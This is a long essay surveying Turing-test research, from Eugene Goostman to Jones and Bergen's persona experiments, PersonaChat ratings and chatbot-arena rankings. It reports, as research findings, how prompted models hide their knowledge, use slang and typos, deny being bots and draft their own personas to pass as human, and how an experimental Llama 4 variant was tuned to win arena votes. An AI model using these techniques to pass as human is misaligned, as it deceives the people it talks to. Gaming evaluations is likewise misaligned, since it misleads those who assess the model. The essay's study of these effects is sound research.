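Warwick and Shah accept that the character might look like a ploy to win sympathy and explain away poor English. They reply that the program seldom revealed who it was supposed to be. The transcripts support this, but a judge can make allowances for a foreigner without knowing which country he comes from. Warwick and Shah also argue that a machine needs some kind of character to pass as a person, which is a reason to give it a character but not to make him 13.

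Warwick and Shah give more credit to the way the program took over conversations by asking questions. They also think its spelling mistakes made it seem human, and that some of the real people were dull or confusing. When Judge 21 asked a woman how many left hands she had, she replied "The same as right hands". The judge called her a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. They think her joke counted against her, while the program's mention of its guinea pig seemed very human.

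These explanations are plausible, but Warwick and Shah admit that some of their analysis is guesswork. They say Goostman often did worse when the judge controlled the conversation, but they don't print the transcripts of the 20 tests in which judges identified it. Without those, readers can't tell whether questions, spelling mistakes or mentions of Ukraine were more common when it fooled the judge.

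Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, disputed that the program had passed (Imperial College London, *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*). He argued that AI was still a long way from human level. Warwick and Shah answered that Turing's test measures whether a machine can communicate like a person for a short time, and has never been a test of human-level intelligence. Shah, one of the organisers, was more cautious about the result in *Turing's Imitation Game* (2016), calling the 30 per cent mark "open to interpretation" and writing that the machines Turing had imagined did not yet exist. Veselov described his program as "more of an entertainment technology".

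### Points for saying nothing

In *Taking the fifth amendment in Turing's imitation game* (2016), Warwick and Shah describe a bigger problem with their scoring, which appeared when some programs broke down. In a 2008 contest, a faulty program called Brother Jerome sent blank or nearly blank replies, and four of its 12 tests ended with an unsure judge. The organisers counted "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine, so Brother Jerome scored 33 per cent, the same as Goostman's winning result in 2014. Another program, Cleverbot, also earned an "unsure" that year after a fault left it silent for a whole conversation.

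Warwick and Shah write that Brother Jerome passed if one applies the rule strictly, though it would be "churlish" to say so. They conclude that a machine could pass by staying silent, which they call a serious flaw in the test. They imagine a persona that would excuse the silence, a middle-aged person who is touchy about their age and stops replying when a judge keeps asking about it.

Dodging a question can leave a judge undecided too, whether the excuse is youth, bad English or a secret.

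### How much did the persona add?

Elbot, one of Goostman's rivals in 2014, presented itself as a robot. It talked about its emotion processor and addressed judges as "you human beings", yet eight of the 30 judges failed to identify it as a machine, only two fewer than with Goostman. The programs differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't measure how much Goostman's persona helped, but it does show that a chatbot of the time could get close to 30 per cent without pretending to be young or foreign. Some judges may have thought Elbot was a person playing a robot for fun, in which case its persona could also have excused machine-like answers.

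A fair test of the persona would also need to compare Goostman with a real 13-year-old from Ukraine, which the published tests don't do. Next to such a child, the program might have looked much less convincing, or the child might have confused the judges just as much.

Of the ten judges the program fooled, only Judge 20 clearly made no allowance for age or language, because that judge thought it was an adult native speaker. The persona may have influenced any of the other nine, or they may have just liked the jokes. The persona may also have counted against the program with some of the 20 judges who recognized it as a machine.

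After the 2012 contest, the AI researcher John Barnden said that having any particular personality would probably help a program persuade judges, but he warned against assuming that this was why Goostman had won. He said that finding out would require comparing two versions of the program, one of them "with personality suppressed". Barnden was the independent adjudicator in 2014, when only one version of Goostman took part, so we don't know how much the persona contributed to the 33 per cent.

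## How much of a language model's pass rate comes from its persona?

Jones and Bergen tested language models with and without a persona, a comparison nobody made for the program Eugene Goostman. In their five-minute tests, a persona raised the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from 35 to 73 per cent and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 38 to 56 per cent. Most of the gain probably came from changes in what the models wrote, including their spelling, but some may have come from judges being more forgiving.

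### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students (average age 21) and 158 people (average age 39) from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human witness. As judges, they met GPT-4.5 with the persona, Llama with the persona, one of those two models without it, and a weaker system, either ELIZA or the older OpenAI model GPT-4o.

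The prompt without a persona told the models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, but it gave them very little guidance on how to behave. Both prompts also included the human players' instructions, recent news, and facts that other participants would know, such as the pay or the psychology courses on offer. The models without a persona therefore didn't lose for lack of this information.

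The table gives the number of games in which judges picked the machine over the real person, out of 1,023 games in all.

| System and judges | With the persona | Without it | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, Prolific | 111 of 147 (76%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 33 |
| GPT-4.5, students | 74 of 107 (69%) | 18 of 65 (28%) | 41 |
| GPT-4.5, both groups | 185 of 254 (73%) | 50 of 141 (35%) | 37 |
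| Llama 3.1, Prolific | 90 of 139 (65%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 18 |
| Llama 3.1, students | 49 of 108 (45%) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 19 |
| Llama 3.1, both groups | 139 of 247 (56%) | 47 of 123 (38%) | 18 |
| GPT-4o, both groups | – | 27 of 125 (22%) | – |
| ELIZA, both groups | – | 31 of 133 (23%) | – |

If we treat every game as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the persona's effect is about 28 to 47 percentage points for GPT-4.5 and 7 to 29 for Llama. Each person judged several games, so the games weren't fully independent, but the effect on GPT-4.5 is far too large to be due to chance. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's pass rate wasn't reliably higher than ELIZA's in either group of judges considered separately.

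Students were harder to fool than the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could test each other on things they had in common, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, students picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over a fellow student, more than two thirds of the time. The persona raised GPT-4.5's pass rate by 41 points with students and 33 points with Prolific workers. It may have helped more with students because it resembled one of them, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

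In a further study, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games of 15 minutes each, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona to GPT-5 instead. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59 per cent), Llama in 84 of 151 (56 per cent) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17 per cent). The persona therefore remained convincing in games three times as long as the earlier ones. But no model played without it, so it is unclear whether it added as much to the pass rate as in the shorter games. Llama's pass rate was nine points lower than among Prolific workers in the five-minute games, which may be due to chance or to the persona becoming less convincing over time.

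### Could careless judges explain the gap?

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, object that people in an earlier version of the five-minute experiments switched between judging and being judged, earned no bonus for a correct verdict, and seemed to get worse with practice. They also think that judges who take ELIZA for a human in about a quarter of games can't be trying very hard.

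These complaints about the pass rates are reasonable, but most of them don't explain the difference between the two prompts. A judge who guesses pushes every pass rate towards 50 per cent, which makes the gap smaller. Only the point about repeated rounds could explain some of the difference. A judge who has just spotted a stiff, formal machine may expect the next one to write the same way, and so be easily fooled by a model that types like a teenager. The persona would then look more effective than it would with a judge who played only one game.

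Rahimov and colleagues also argue that no machine should beat real people more than half the time, so a pass rate well above 50 per cent means that the test was flawed. Jones and Bergen answer that judges compare each witness with their own idea of a human, and that a machine can fit this idea better than a real person does. If so, a sound test could produce the 73 per cent pass rate, but the result also means that judges could to some extent tell GPT-4.5 with the persona apart from people and drew the wrong conclusion about which was human.

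Rahimov and colleagues ran their own comparison with a version of Llama about 400 times smaller. Their prompt described a real person with emotions, sarcasm and quirks, who makes typos, hesitates, changes their mind and tells personal anecdotes, but it gave no age or nationality. In a two-minute test with one witness, judges took the model for human in 13 of 41 conversations without this prompt and 23 of 41 with it. In a five-minute, three-party test, which had a quiz to filter out inattentive people and a bonus for correct verdicts, they did so in 2 of 29 without the prompt and 9 of 31 with it.

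The persona prompt added 24 points to the model's pass rate in the two-party test and 22 in the three-party test. If it worked mainly by getting judges to excuse the model's flaws, it should have helped more in the two-party test. The two gains are too close to suggest this, but with so few judges, either could be as small as 4 points or as large as 40. In a screenshot of the three-party test, a witness, presumably the model, denies being a bot and says it is "just a person with a bad accent". It is unclear whether the judge accepted this excuse, which makes little sense in a typed conversation.

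### The earlier two-party tests

Jones and Bergen had been using personas for some time. In their first study, from 2023, the best prompt for GPT-4 had a pass rate of 49.7 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for real people, according to Wellyanto and colleagues. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) then reported the 54 per cent pass rate for GPT-4 in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They also tested GPT-4o with the same persona prompt on students, who judged it to be human 77 per cent of the time and real people to be human 71 per cent of the time.

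GPT-4o's pass rate was 22 per cent in the later three-party experiments, 55 points lower than in the two-party test, where it had a persona. The three-party experiments used a harder format and never gave GPT-4o the persona, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from each change.

### What was in the prompt

The persona prompt described an introverted 19-year-old who follows internet culture, knows little outside a few interests and doesn't take the game very seriously. It also specified slang, missing punctuation and very short replies.

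Any of these traits could have raised the pass rate without the others. Missing punctuation, for example, makes the text look less like a chatbot's, whatever persona the model adopts. Limited knowledge stops the model from giving detailed factual explanations in casual conversation. The age and temperament make these traits seem to belong to one person, but a judge could find the messages convincing without thinking about the writer's age.

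Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models, so an average persona might add much less to the pass rate. They also didn't test the identity without the slang, or the short replies without the identity.

The version without an assigned persona still had one to some extent. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues point out that a model always plays some character, and that ChatGPT's usual one is a helpful assistant. In their minimal prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model to seem human but didn't specify what kind of human, so it probably kept much of the assistant's manner. Many judges would have recognised that manner from using chatbots. Some of the 37 points may therefore come from removing it, in which case a very different persona, such as a curt, middle-aged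 plumber, might have done as well as the teenager.

### Changed words or kinder judges?

Nobody told the judges about the 19-year-old persona, so the difference in pass rate between the two prompts is the persona's total effect. It can't show how far the judges' standards fell, or whether they fell at all.

The same prompt helped GPT-4.5 about twice as much as it helped Llama, a larger difference than chance would readily produce. GPT-4.5 probably played the part better, since the two models should have gained about equally if the idea of a bored teenager had been enough to soften the judges. A better performance could also have made the judges more forgiving by making the teenager easier to imagine, but that effect would still have depended on what the model wrote.

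The judges' reasons also mostly concern the text. The largest group, 27 per cent, were about linguistic style, such as a typo or wording that seemed more human. Another 23 per cent were about how the conversation went. One judge complained that a witness "kept avoiding questions", so evasion can evidently still count against a witness. But judges may still have made allowances that these reasons don't show, because a judge who has excused something may not think to mention it, and many could only say that they had a feeling.

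In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) showed newer language models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiments, leaving out the shortest ones, and asked which witness in each pair was human. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of the people who had judged the same games live. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

| Judge | Machine without the persona | Machine with the persona |
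| --- | --- | --- |
| People, in the live games | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | 93.4% | 57.6% |

The persona lowered the accuracy of the language-model judges even more than that of the human judges. But it made little difference to GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable a text's words are to a language model. GPTZero was right about 89 per cent of the pairs overall. The persona had therefore removed the signs that a reader looks for, but the models' writing still differed from people's in statistical ways that no judge could calculate during a chat.

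If the persona had only made the human judges more lenient, they would also have become less accurate while the detector stayed accurate. But leniency is less likely to be the main explanation, because the language models that acted as judges made the same kind of mistake and had no reason to feel sorry for a shy student. The models may have learned from human writing to expect less of teenagers, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Still, the simpler explanation is that the persona hid the clues that both human and model judges depend on.

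GPTZero was right only 59 per cent of the time when the machine was ELIZA, while both language models identified ELIZA in every case. ELIZA's sentences lack the statistical patterns of a language model's, but anyone who reads them can see that something is wrong. GPT-4.5 with the persona wrote messages that read well but still had those patterns.

### From too little knowledge to too much

ELIZA, PARRY and Eugene Goostman knew too little to hold an ordinary conversation, and their characters made this seem natural. A modern language model is more likely to arouse suspicion by knowing too much. It can discuss medieval taxation, Korean grammar and engine repair within five minutes, which few volunteers on Prolific can do. A persona with limited knowledge now helps mainly by hiding how much the model knows.

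Bergen said much the same in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, explaining that the models won because they "made mistakes like a human would", not because of their knowledge. His co-author Jones listed fallibility among the human traits that models can display with the right prompt.

Judges have begun to treat ignorance as a sign that a witness is human. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge, such as one saying the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know", were among the most accurate. These verdicts would have been no better than guesses if the machines had lacked the same knowledge as often as the people did. Jones and Bergen don't say how many of these verdicts came from games against a model with the persona, so the clue may have worked mainly against models that didn't hide their knowledge.

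The likelihood ratio shows why hiding knowledge is so effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge asks an obscure history question to which 90 per cent of people, but only 5 per cent of ordinary chatbots, would answer "idk". That answer multiplies the odds that the witness is human by 18, so a judge who started at 50 per cent should now be about 95 per cent sure. If a prompt makes a model answer "idk" as often as people do, the answer no longer distinguishes the model from a person and the judge should stay at 50 per cent, but a judge who doesn't know about the prompt will still go up to 95 per cent.

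With Eugene Goostman, a judge who excused a mistake had to accept that a child might well make it. Here the judge is right about how often people don't know the answer but wrong about how often a machine would admit to not knowing. The persona makes the mistake count in the machine's favour, so the judge has nothing to excuse and hasn't lowered any standard.

Judges may still have made allowances for the teenager's lack of effort. The human witnesses were supposed to convince the judge that they were human, and a witness who replies "lol idk" to everything isn't doing that. But a judge who pictures a student playing for course credit may think this is normal, and some of the real students probably did behave that way. The experiments don't show how often judges reasoned like this.

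Asking the judge questions, an old way for a program to excuse its ignorance, may now count against it. Warwick and Shah gave this habit much of the credit for Goostman's success. But in Jones and Bergen's experiments, verdicts based on how a witness handled questions were among the most accurate. Their example is "Witness B always asks question back", which was presumably a judge's reason for thinking Witness B was the machine. People who have used chatbots know that chatbots often end a message with a question.

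### Can a model hide what it knows?

Milička and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could play young children. They ran 1,296 simulated conversations between a parent and a child aged one to six, with the model supplying the child's lines. In one task, the parent uses puppets to show a boy called Maxi putting chocolate in a cupboard and leaving. Maxi's mother then moves it to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

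The right answer is that Maxi will look in the cupboard, because he doesn't know that his mother moved the chocolate to the drawer. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, but most children answer correctly from about age four. As the age of the simulated child rose, the models' answers generally became longer, more complex and more often correct, so the models could perform below their ability in both language and reasoning to suit a character.

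Models playing young children sometimes simplified their language but not their reasoning. GPT-4 often answered the chocolate question correctly even when playing a one-year-old. In one conversation, a simulated one-year-old replied "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like a baby but shows an understanding of Maxi's mistaken belief. In another, a simulated two-year-old correctly answered "Cupboard!", and the model added a note that a child of that age might not understand such things.

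A judge who knew about children could use slips like these to expose a model. But nobody judged these conversations, both models are now several generations old, and a one-year-old is an extreme case. A 19-year-old who doesn't know much history is far easier to play, because the model only has to leave things out. Milička and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a father without a calculator, and he couldn't work out a sum exactly. The imaginary witness in Turing's 1950 paper made a similar mistake.

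### A model that wrote its own part

Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human but might not be as good at working out how to do so, since they did badly until someone described a character to them. The May 2026 Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* gives some reason to doubt this about newer models. The researchers told GPT-5.2 about their experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator.

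GPT-5.2 proposed a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who chats casually, doesn't know everything, and may forget details, dodge questions, use sarcasm or be unsure. The prompt also included warnings against lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly approval and understanding everything too quickly. This character is close to Jones and Bergen's teenager, who is also young, brief and limited in knowledge. GPT-5.2 may have inferred which habits give chatbots away, or it may have picked up the idea from texts about earlier Turing tests.

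The researchers used this prompt and added an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Each of the 36 participants acted as a judge and a human witness at the same time, and sent every question to both a person and the model. The games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. The final verdicts were split almost evenly, so the model passed.

Judges did worst when they relied on language as a clue. The researchers had expected Finnish to be difficult for the model, partly because there is less Finnish text to learn from and partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the formal written language. They sorted the 178 rounds of questioning by the kind of clue the judge relied on, and scored each kind by subtracting the share of incorrect verdicts from the share of correct ones. A score of zero means judges were right as often as they were wrong.

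| What the judge relied on | Rounds | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges looked first at language, which had been the most reliable clue in older imitation games, where people pretended to belong to a group that wasn't theirs. Human outsiders have to learn a group's slang from its members, but a language model can learn it from text, so judges who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human were usually wrong.

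The test doesn't show how much GPT-5.2's persona contributed, because the model never played without it. The researchers acknowledge that matching the length of the human's answer may also have helped. With only 36 final verdicts, the result is compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. It is clearer that colloquial language failed as a clue, which suggests that the casual style in the prompt contributed much to the model's success.

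A more specialised identity can be harder to maintain. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran a Turing test among rock climbers. According to *Cultural Competence in Context*, the model knew the facts and slang of climbing but couldn't talk convincingly about fear, other bodily experiences or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least useful, and suggest this is because models have read so much about experiences such as being in love. The climbers may have done better because they knew from practice what fear on a rock face is like and could tell when an answer was too general.

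A judge who climbs knows what to ask a system that pretends to be a climber. A system posing as a bored 19-year-old claims no particular expertise, so it is hard to think of a question that such a person must be able to answer. Early programs benefited from this too, but a language model could answer many of the questions and has to hold back to stay in character.

### Is it all cheap tricks?

Jones and Bergen consider the objection that their models passed through "cheap tricks", such as using grammar and words that people don't associate with AI. They accept that the judges' interest in style partly supports the objection. But they reply that to pass a three-party test, a machine has to seem more human than at least half of the real people it's compared with, not just plausible, and they conclude that tricks alone can't achieve this.

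ELIZA's results partly support the view that a persona can help a program pass. Some judges thought ELIZA was too rude and evasive to be an AI, yet it lost more than three quarters of its games. A program has to be able to follow a conversation before using slang will help it much.

Once the human and the model can both follow the conversation, a superficial difference may be enough to decide the verdict. Most of the five-minute games contained only a few exchanges of small talk, which GPT-4.5 could manage with or without a persona. Its underlying abilities were the same under both prompts, but it won about a third of its games without the persona and nearly three quarters with it. Playing the character well takes skill, and a weaker model might have overdone the slang, but GPT-4.5 still needed the persona prompt to win most of its games.

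A casual style can persuade a judge even when a real person gives a more specific answer. The Finnish judge who took a missing comma and the word "gonna" as signs of a human had asked what advice the witnesses would give to their 10-year-old selves. One said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The other, apparently the model, said not to worry so much about what others think. The judge chose the second witness as the human.

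The reply also depends on the contest between the two witnesses being fair. The human witnesses had to convince the judge too, but nobody had given them a character or tested five ways of typing to find the one that judges liked best. A 39-year-old who writes in polite, complete sentences could easily look more like a chatbot than a model that omits commas. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

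They have a better answer to a related objection, that a model which needs such a detailed prompt hasn't really passed. Every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it didn't need the prompt. It would be odd to say that the model had passed in one case and failed in the other. This argument supports the claim that the system passed, but it doesn't show that the system would beat people who had received the same coaching.

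Wellyanto and colleagues came closer to testing that in part of their study of clones. Judges chatted with a language model and a friend of one of the researchers, both imitating that researcher, and had to say which was the real researcher. They chose the model in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, the model's true success rate could be from about 40 to 89 per cent, and imitating a friend is a different skill from typing like a bored student. Still, in these rounds the model did at least as well as people who were also playing a part.

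## Do characters raise scores in dialogue ratings and chatbot arenas?

In experiments from 2018 to 2022, giving a dialogue system a character did little to raise its ratings and sometimes lowered them. In chatbot arenas, where users vote for the better of two answers, a chatty style seems to win votes. But people can enjoy an answer more without tolerating its mistakes more, and most of these ratings and votes can't distinguish the two.

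### Personas built from hobbies

Early neural chatbots often contradicted themselves, for instance by mentioning a dog and later denying that they had pets. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) tried to fix this with PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. Online workers wrote 1,155 personas, each with at least five short sentences such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children". Other workers played these characters while getting to know each other. The researchers trained chatbots on the conversations and gave some of them a persona to draw on when choosing a reply.

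Raters then chatted with a system, thinking it was another worker. They scored its fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5, and guessed which of two personas it had been playing. One type of system wrote its replies word by word, and another picked them from the training conversations. Each row of the table averages about 100 conversations.

| Partner | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Persona identified |
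| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes replies, no persona | 3.17 | 3.18 | 2.98 | 51% |
| Writes replies, persona | 3.08 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 72% |
| Picks replies, no persona | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Picks replies, persona | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 81% |
| Human, persona | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona made systems more consistent but not more engaging. The gains in consistency are small enough to be chance, given how much individual ratings varied. The drop in engagingness for the system that picked its replies, from 3.88 to 3.50, is less likely to be chance, and it occurred even though raters could often tell which character the system was playing.

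Eugene Goostman's persona as a 13-year-old Ukrainian gave judges some reason to expect odd English or gaps in knowledge, but a PersonaChat persona's fondness for skiing explains hardly any mistakes. PersonaChat therefore tests whether a character makes a system more appealing, and provides little evidence on whether a character can excuse the system's failures.

Recognisable characters were also not always enjoyable to talk to in a contest based on PersonaChat. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, report that paid raters answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. The winning system scored 3.11 and humans scored 3.48. Raters identified the persona of the ADAPT Centre's system 93 per cent of the time, but gave it only 1.6 for enjoyment. Dinan and colleagues often saw systems repeat their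 persona sentences almost word for word, which makes a character easy to identify but tiresome to talk to.

The organisers also let volunteers chat with the systems, but threw out those ratings because so many of the conversations were senseless or offensive. In one, the human typed little except "Bye" and the bot received 5 out of 5, a score that doesn't show that the rater had excused any flaws in the bot's replies.

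In a more careful comparison, Ji, Graham and colleagues tested five systems with and without a persona (*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, 2022). They asked raters how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting". Because some raters are harsher than others, they expressed each score relative to that rater's own average and spread.

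Ji and colleagues tested five systems with and without a persona. Four did better overall without one, and the fifth did about equally well either way. The two best systems scored 0.22 and 0.25 standard deviations lower with a persona. Their scores fell most for staying on topic, where the best system dropped from 0.96 to 0.40. Perhaps it brought up its own hobbies too often. But even when raters were told to talk about a sentence taken from the persona, the same system stayed on topic better without the persona.

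Ji and colleagues' raters knew they were assessing chatbots, while Zhang and colleagues' raters thought they were talking to people. The persona didn't help in either experiment, so what raters believed about their partner probably doesn't fully explain its failure.

Ji and colleagues also secretly gave every rater a system that answered at random and with scrambled phrases, rather like RANDOM-PARRY. In the first run, 76 of the 249 raters didn't score it reliably lower than the ordinary systems, and the researchers discarded their ratings. Some of these raters may have been lenient, but careless raters can produce similar scores. Ji and colleagues say that many online workers give everything a high score in the hope of passing quality checks.

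### Enjoyable without seeming human

Ratings of engagingness, humanlikeness and sense can diverge even when the same people give all three. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested 28 versions of a PersonaChat system, each with over 100 raters. The versions differed in how often they repeated themselves, asked questions or used rare words, and in how closely they responded to what the rater had said.

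After the researchers adjusted for harsh and generous raters, the most engaging version scored 2.99 out of 4 for engagingness, almost the same as the humans' 3.04. It scored 3.47 for making sense, fairly close to the humans' 3.68, but its 2.35 for humanness was far below their 3.35. On the humanness scale, 2 meant "probably a bot" and 3 meant "probably a human", so raters found this version about as engaging as a person even though they often suspected it was a bot.

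This version asked a question in about two thirds of its replies. Asking questions helps keep a conversation going, and in Turing tests it let weak programs avoid answering. See and colleagues' raters seem to have liked the questions for their own sake. Even when another version asked a question in nearly every reply, only 12 per cent of raters complained that it asked too many. But in ConvAI2, Dinan and colleagues suspected that asking too many questions had lowered the second-placed system's score.

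See and colleagues also made some versions use rarer words, which let them say more specific things. Raters scored one of these lower than a plainer version for making sense (3.50 against 3.68 before adjustment). Yet when other raters compared conversations with the two versions side by side, they chose the one with rarer words as more interesting 84 per cent of the time, often saying it gave more information.

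The first group of raters marked the livelier version down for making less sense than the plainer one, so its language hadn't made them excuse the nonsense. The second group had to say only which speaker was more interesting, and could answer truthfully without excusing anything. These results therefore aren't evidence that people forgive nonsense in an interesting speaker.

### The question and the method matter

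See and colleagues found hardly any difference in interestingness when raters scored those two versions separately, with averages of 3.06 and 2.96. The large preference appeared only when people compared conversations directly.

The wording of the question also matters. In *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), raters compared two finished conversations and chose between the speakers. In a trial of different wordings, 86.7 per cent of raters agreed when they were told to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and asked which was more interesting. Only 69.6 per cent agreed when they were asked which was "more boring to talk to". The trial used one pair of conversations and about 20 raters per question, so chance could explain much of this gap.

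Changing the quality that people judged had a clearer effect. Li and colleagues compared humans with a system that could look up facts in Wikipedia. Raters chose the system as more knowledgeable in 53 per cent of comparisons, but as more engaging in only 38 per cent. The system would therefore be level with people on a leaderboard for knowledge but well behind them on one for engagement.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared two models of the same size, only one of which was specially trained on conversations. Raters who chose between the models' replies during a live chat judged the trained model more human on most turns in 93 per cent of conversations. Other raters, who compared completed conversations, picked it only 54 per cent of the time. Counting the winner of each conversation exaggerates this difference, since the trained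 model won 84 per cent of the individual replies. But Smith and colleagues also suggest that people notice a nonsensical reply more easily when they are taking part in the conversation.

They also tested the effect of length by forcing one copy of a model to write at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply. Raters who saw complete conversations side by side thought the wordier copy sounded more human 77 per cent of the time. Scores from people who rated one copy at a time implied a win rate of only 59 per cent. A difference in length is easy to notice when two answers appear side by side, as they do in chatbot arenas.

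These scores come from outdated systems. The largest of Smith and colleagues' models had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the older systems repeated themselves so badly that fixing this improved their ratings far more than any persona did. Current models rarely have such basic problems, so a persona may help them more.

More recently, *Vibe Check* (2025), a study of chatbots that help people with practical tasks, gave some support for this. The study varied how strongly a language model expressed a personality. People rated a medium level above a low one for intelligence, trust, enjoyment, likeability, humanlikeness and willingness to use the chatbot. The median trust score was 5.90 for the medium level and 5.35 for the low one. However, the strongest level scored below the medium one for intelligence (4.00 against 4.60) and likeability.

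The ratings of intelligence are the most relevant here because they seem to measure competence. Raters may have been generous to a chatbot they liked, or its personality may have led it to give better explanations. Asking more questions doesn't by itself show which explanation is right. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) uses separate scales for competence ("intelligent", "capable", "effective") and warmth ("kind", "friendly", "warm", "sociable"), which is better than a single score for quality. But a rater who likes a chatbot may call it capable as well as kind, and only a record of its mistakes would show whether that rating was too generous.

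### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

Visitors to the best-known public arena, described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), can declare a tie instead of voting for one of the two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that ranking models by their share of wins, the simplest method, ignores the strength of their opponents. A model could rise in such a ranking just by facing weak opponents.

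The site first used Elo ratings, which come from chess, and then switched to the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each language model a strength, β, and predicts the result of a vote from the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the strengths are equal, each model has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The site finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes, so a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one. It then converts the strengths to a scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64 per cent.

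Other arenas use the same formula. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) ranks AI coding agents by having people play two games that the agents built and vote for the better one. It counts a tie or a vote that both games are bad as half a win for each side, so two bad games affect the ranking in the same way as two equally good ones.

An arena score is relative to other systems. If voters became more tolerant of errors in every model, the standard would fall, but the ranking could stay roughly the same. As in a three-party Turing test, such general leniency gives a persona no advantage. To move up, a system needs voters to like it more than its rivals or to forgive its errors more readily than theirs.

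Voters also differ widely in how carefully they judge answers. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) observes that Chatbot Arena's filters were better suited to catching automated voters than to separating thoughtful votes from poor ones. A user who votes for a cheerful but wrong answer may have forgiven the mistake, missed it, or stopped reading before reaching it.

### Adjusting for style

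A ranking can take account of style by adding another term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · (z_A − z_B))

Here z is a list of measurements of each answer's style, and γ measures how strongly each one is associated with winning. If long answers tend to win even after accounting for which models wrote them, γ for length is positive. The adjusted strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same measured style.

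*RSI Arena* (2026) rates models with the same method as the public site now called Arena. It measures each answer's length in tokens and counts its headings, list items and bolded passages. In one stage of its voting, the coefficient for length was 0.394 (95 per cent interval 0.242 to 0.559). In another it was 0.169, but the interval ran from −0.036 to 0.370, so length might have had no effect. Arena's own coefficient for length in 2024 was 0.249. If that is a change in natural log-odds, one extra unit of standardised length would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to 56 per cent.

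A longer answer may also be more complete, so these figures don't show that padding an answer will win votes, and correcting for length may remove some credit for real quality. Smith and colleagues' test is better evidence that length itself matters, because they changed only the minimum length of the model's replies.

The four measurements in *RSI Arena* also leave out most of what people would call personality. They don't count jokes, flattery or emojis, or capture warmth in a short, plain answer. Researchers could add such traits to z, for example by counting emojis or scoring how friendly an answer sounds. Unless they do, a charming model will keep any advantage its charm brings, except the part that comes from writing longer or more heavily formatted answers.

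### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on the site then called LMArena. The launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, attributes the score to "an experimental chat version". The version people could download was different.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the users' requests and the models' answers. In this data, the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta had tuned the model for the arena.

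Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected of companies. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking and to update its rules so that evaluations would be fair and reproducible.

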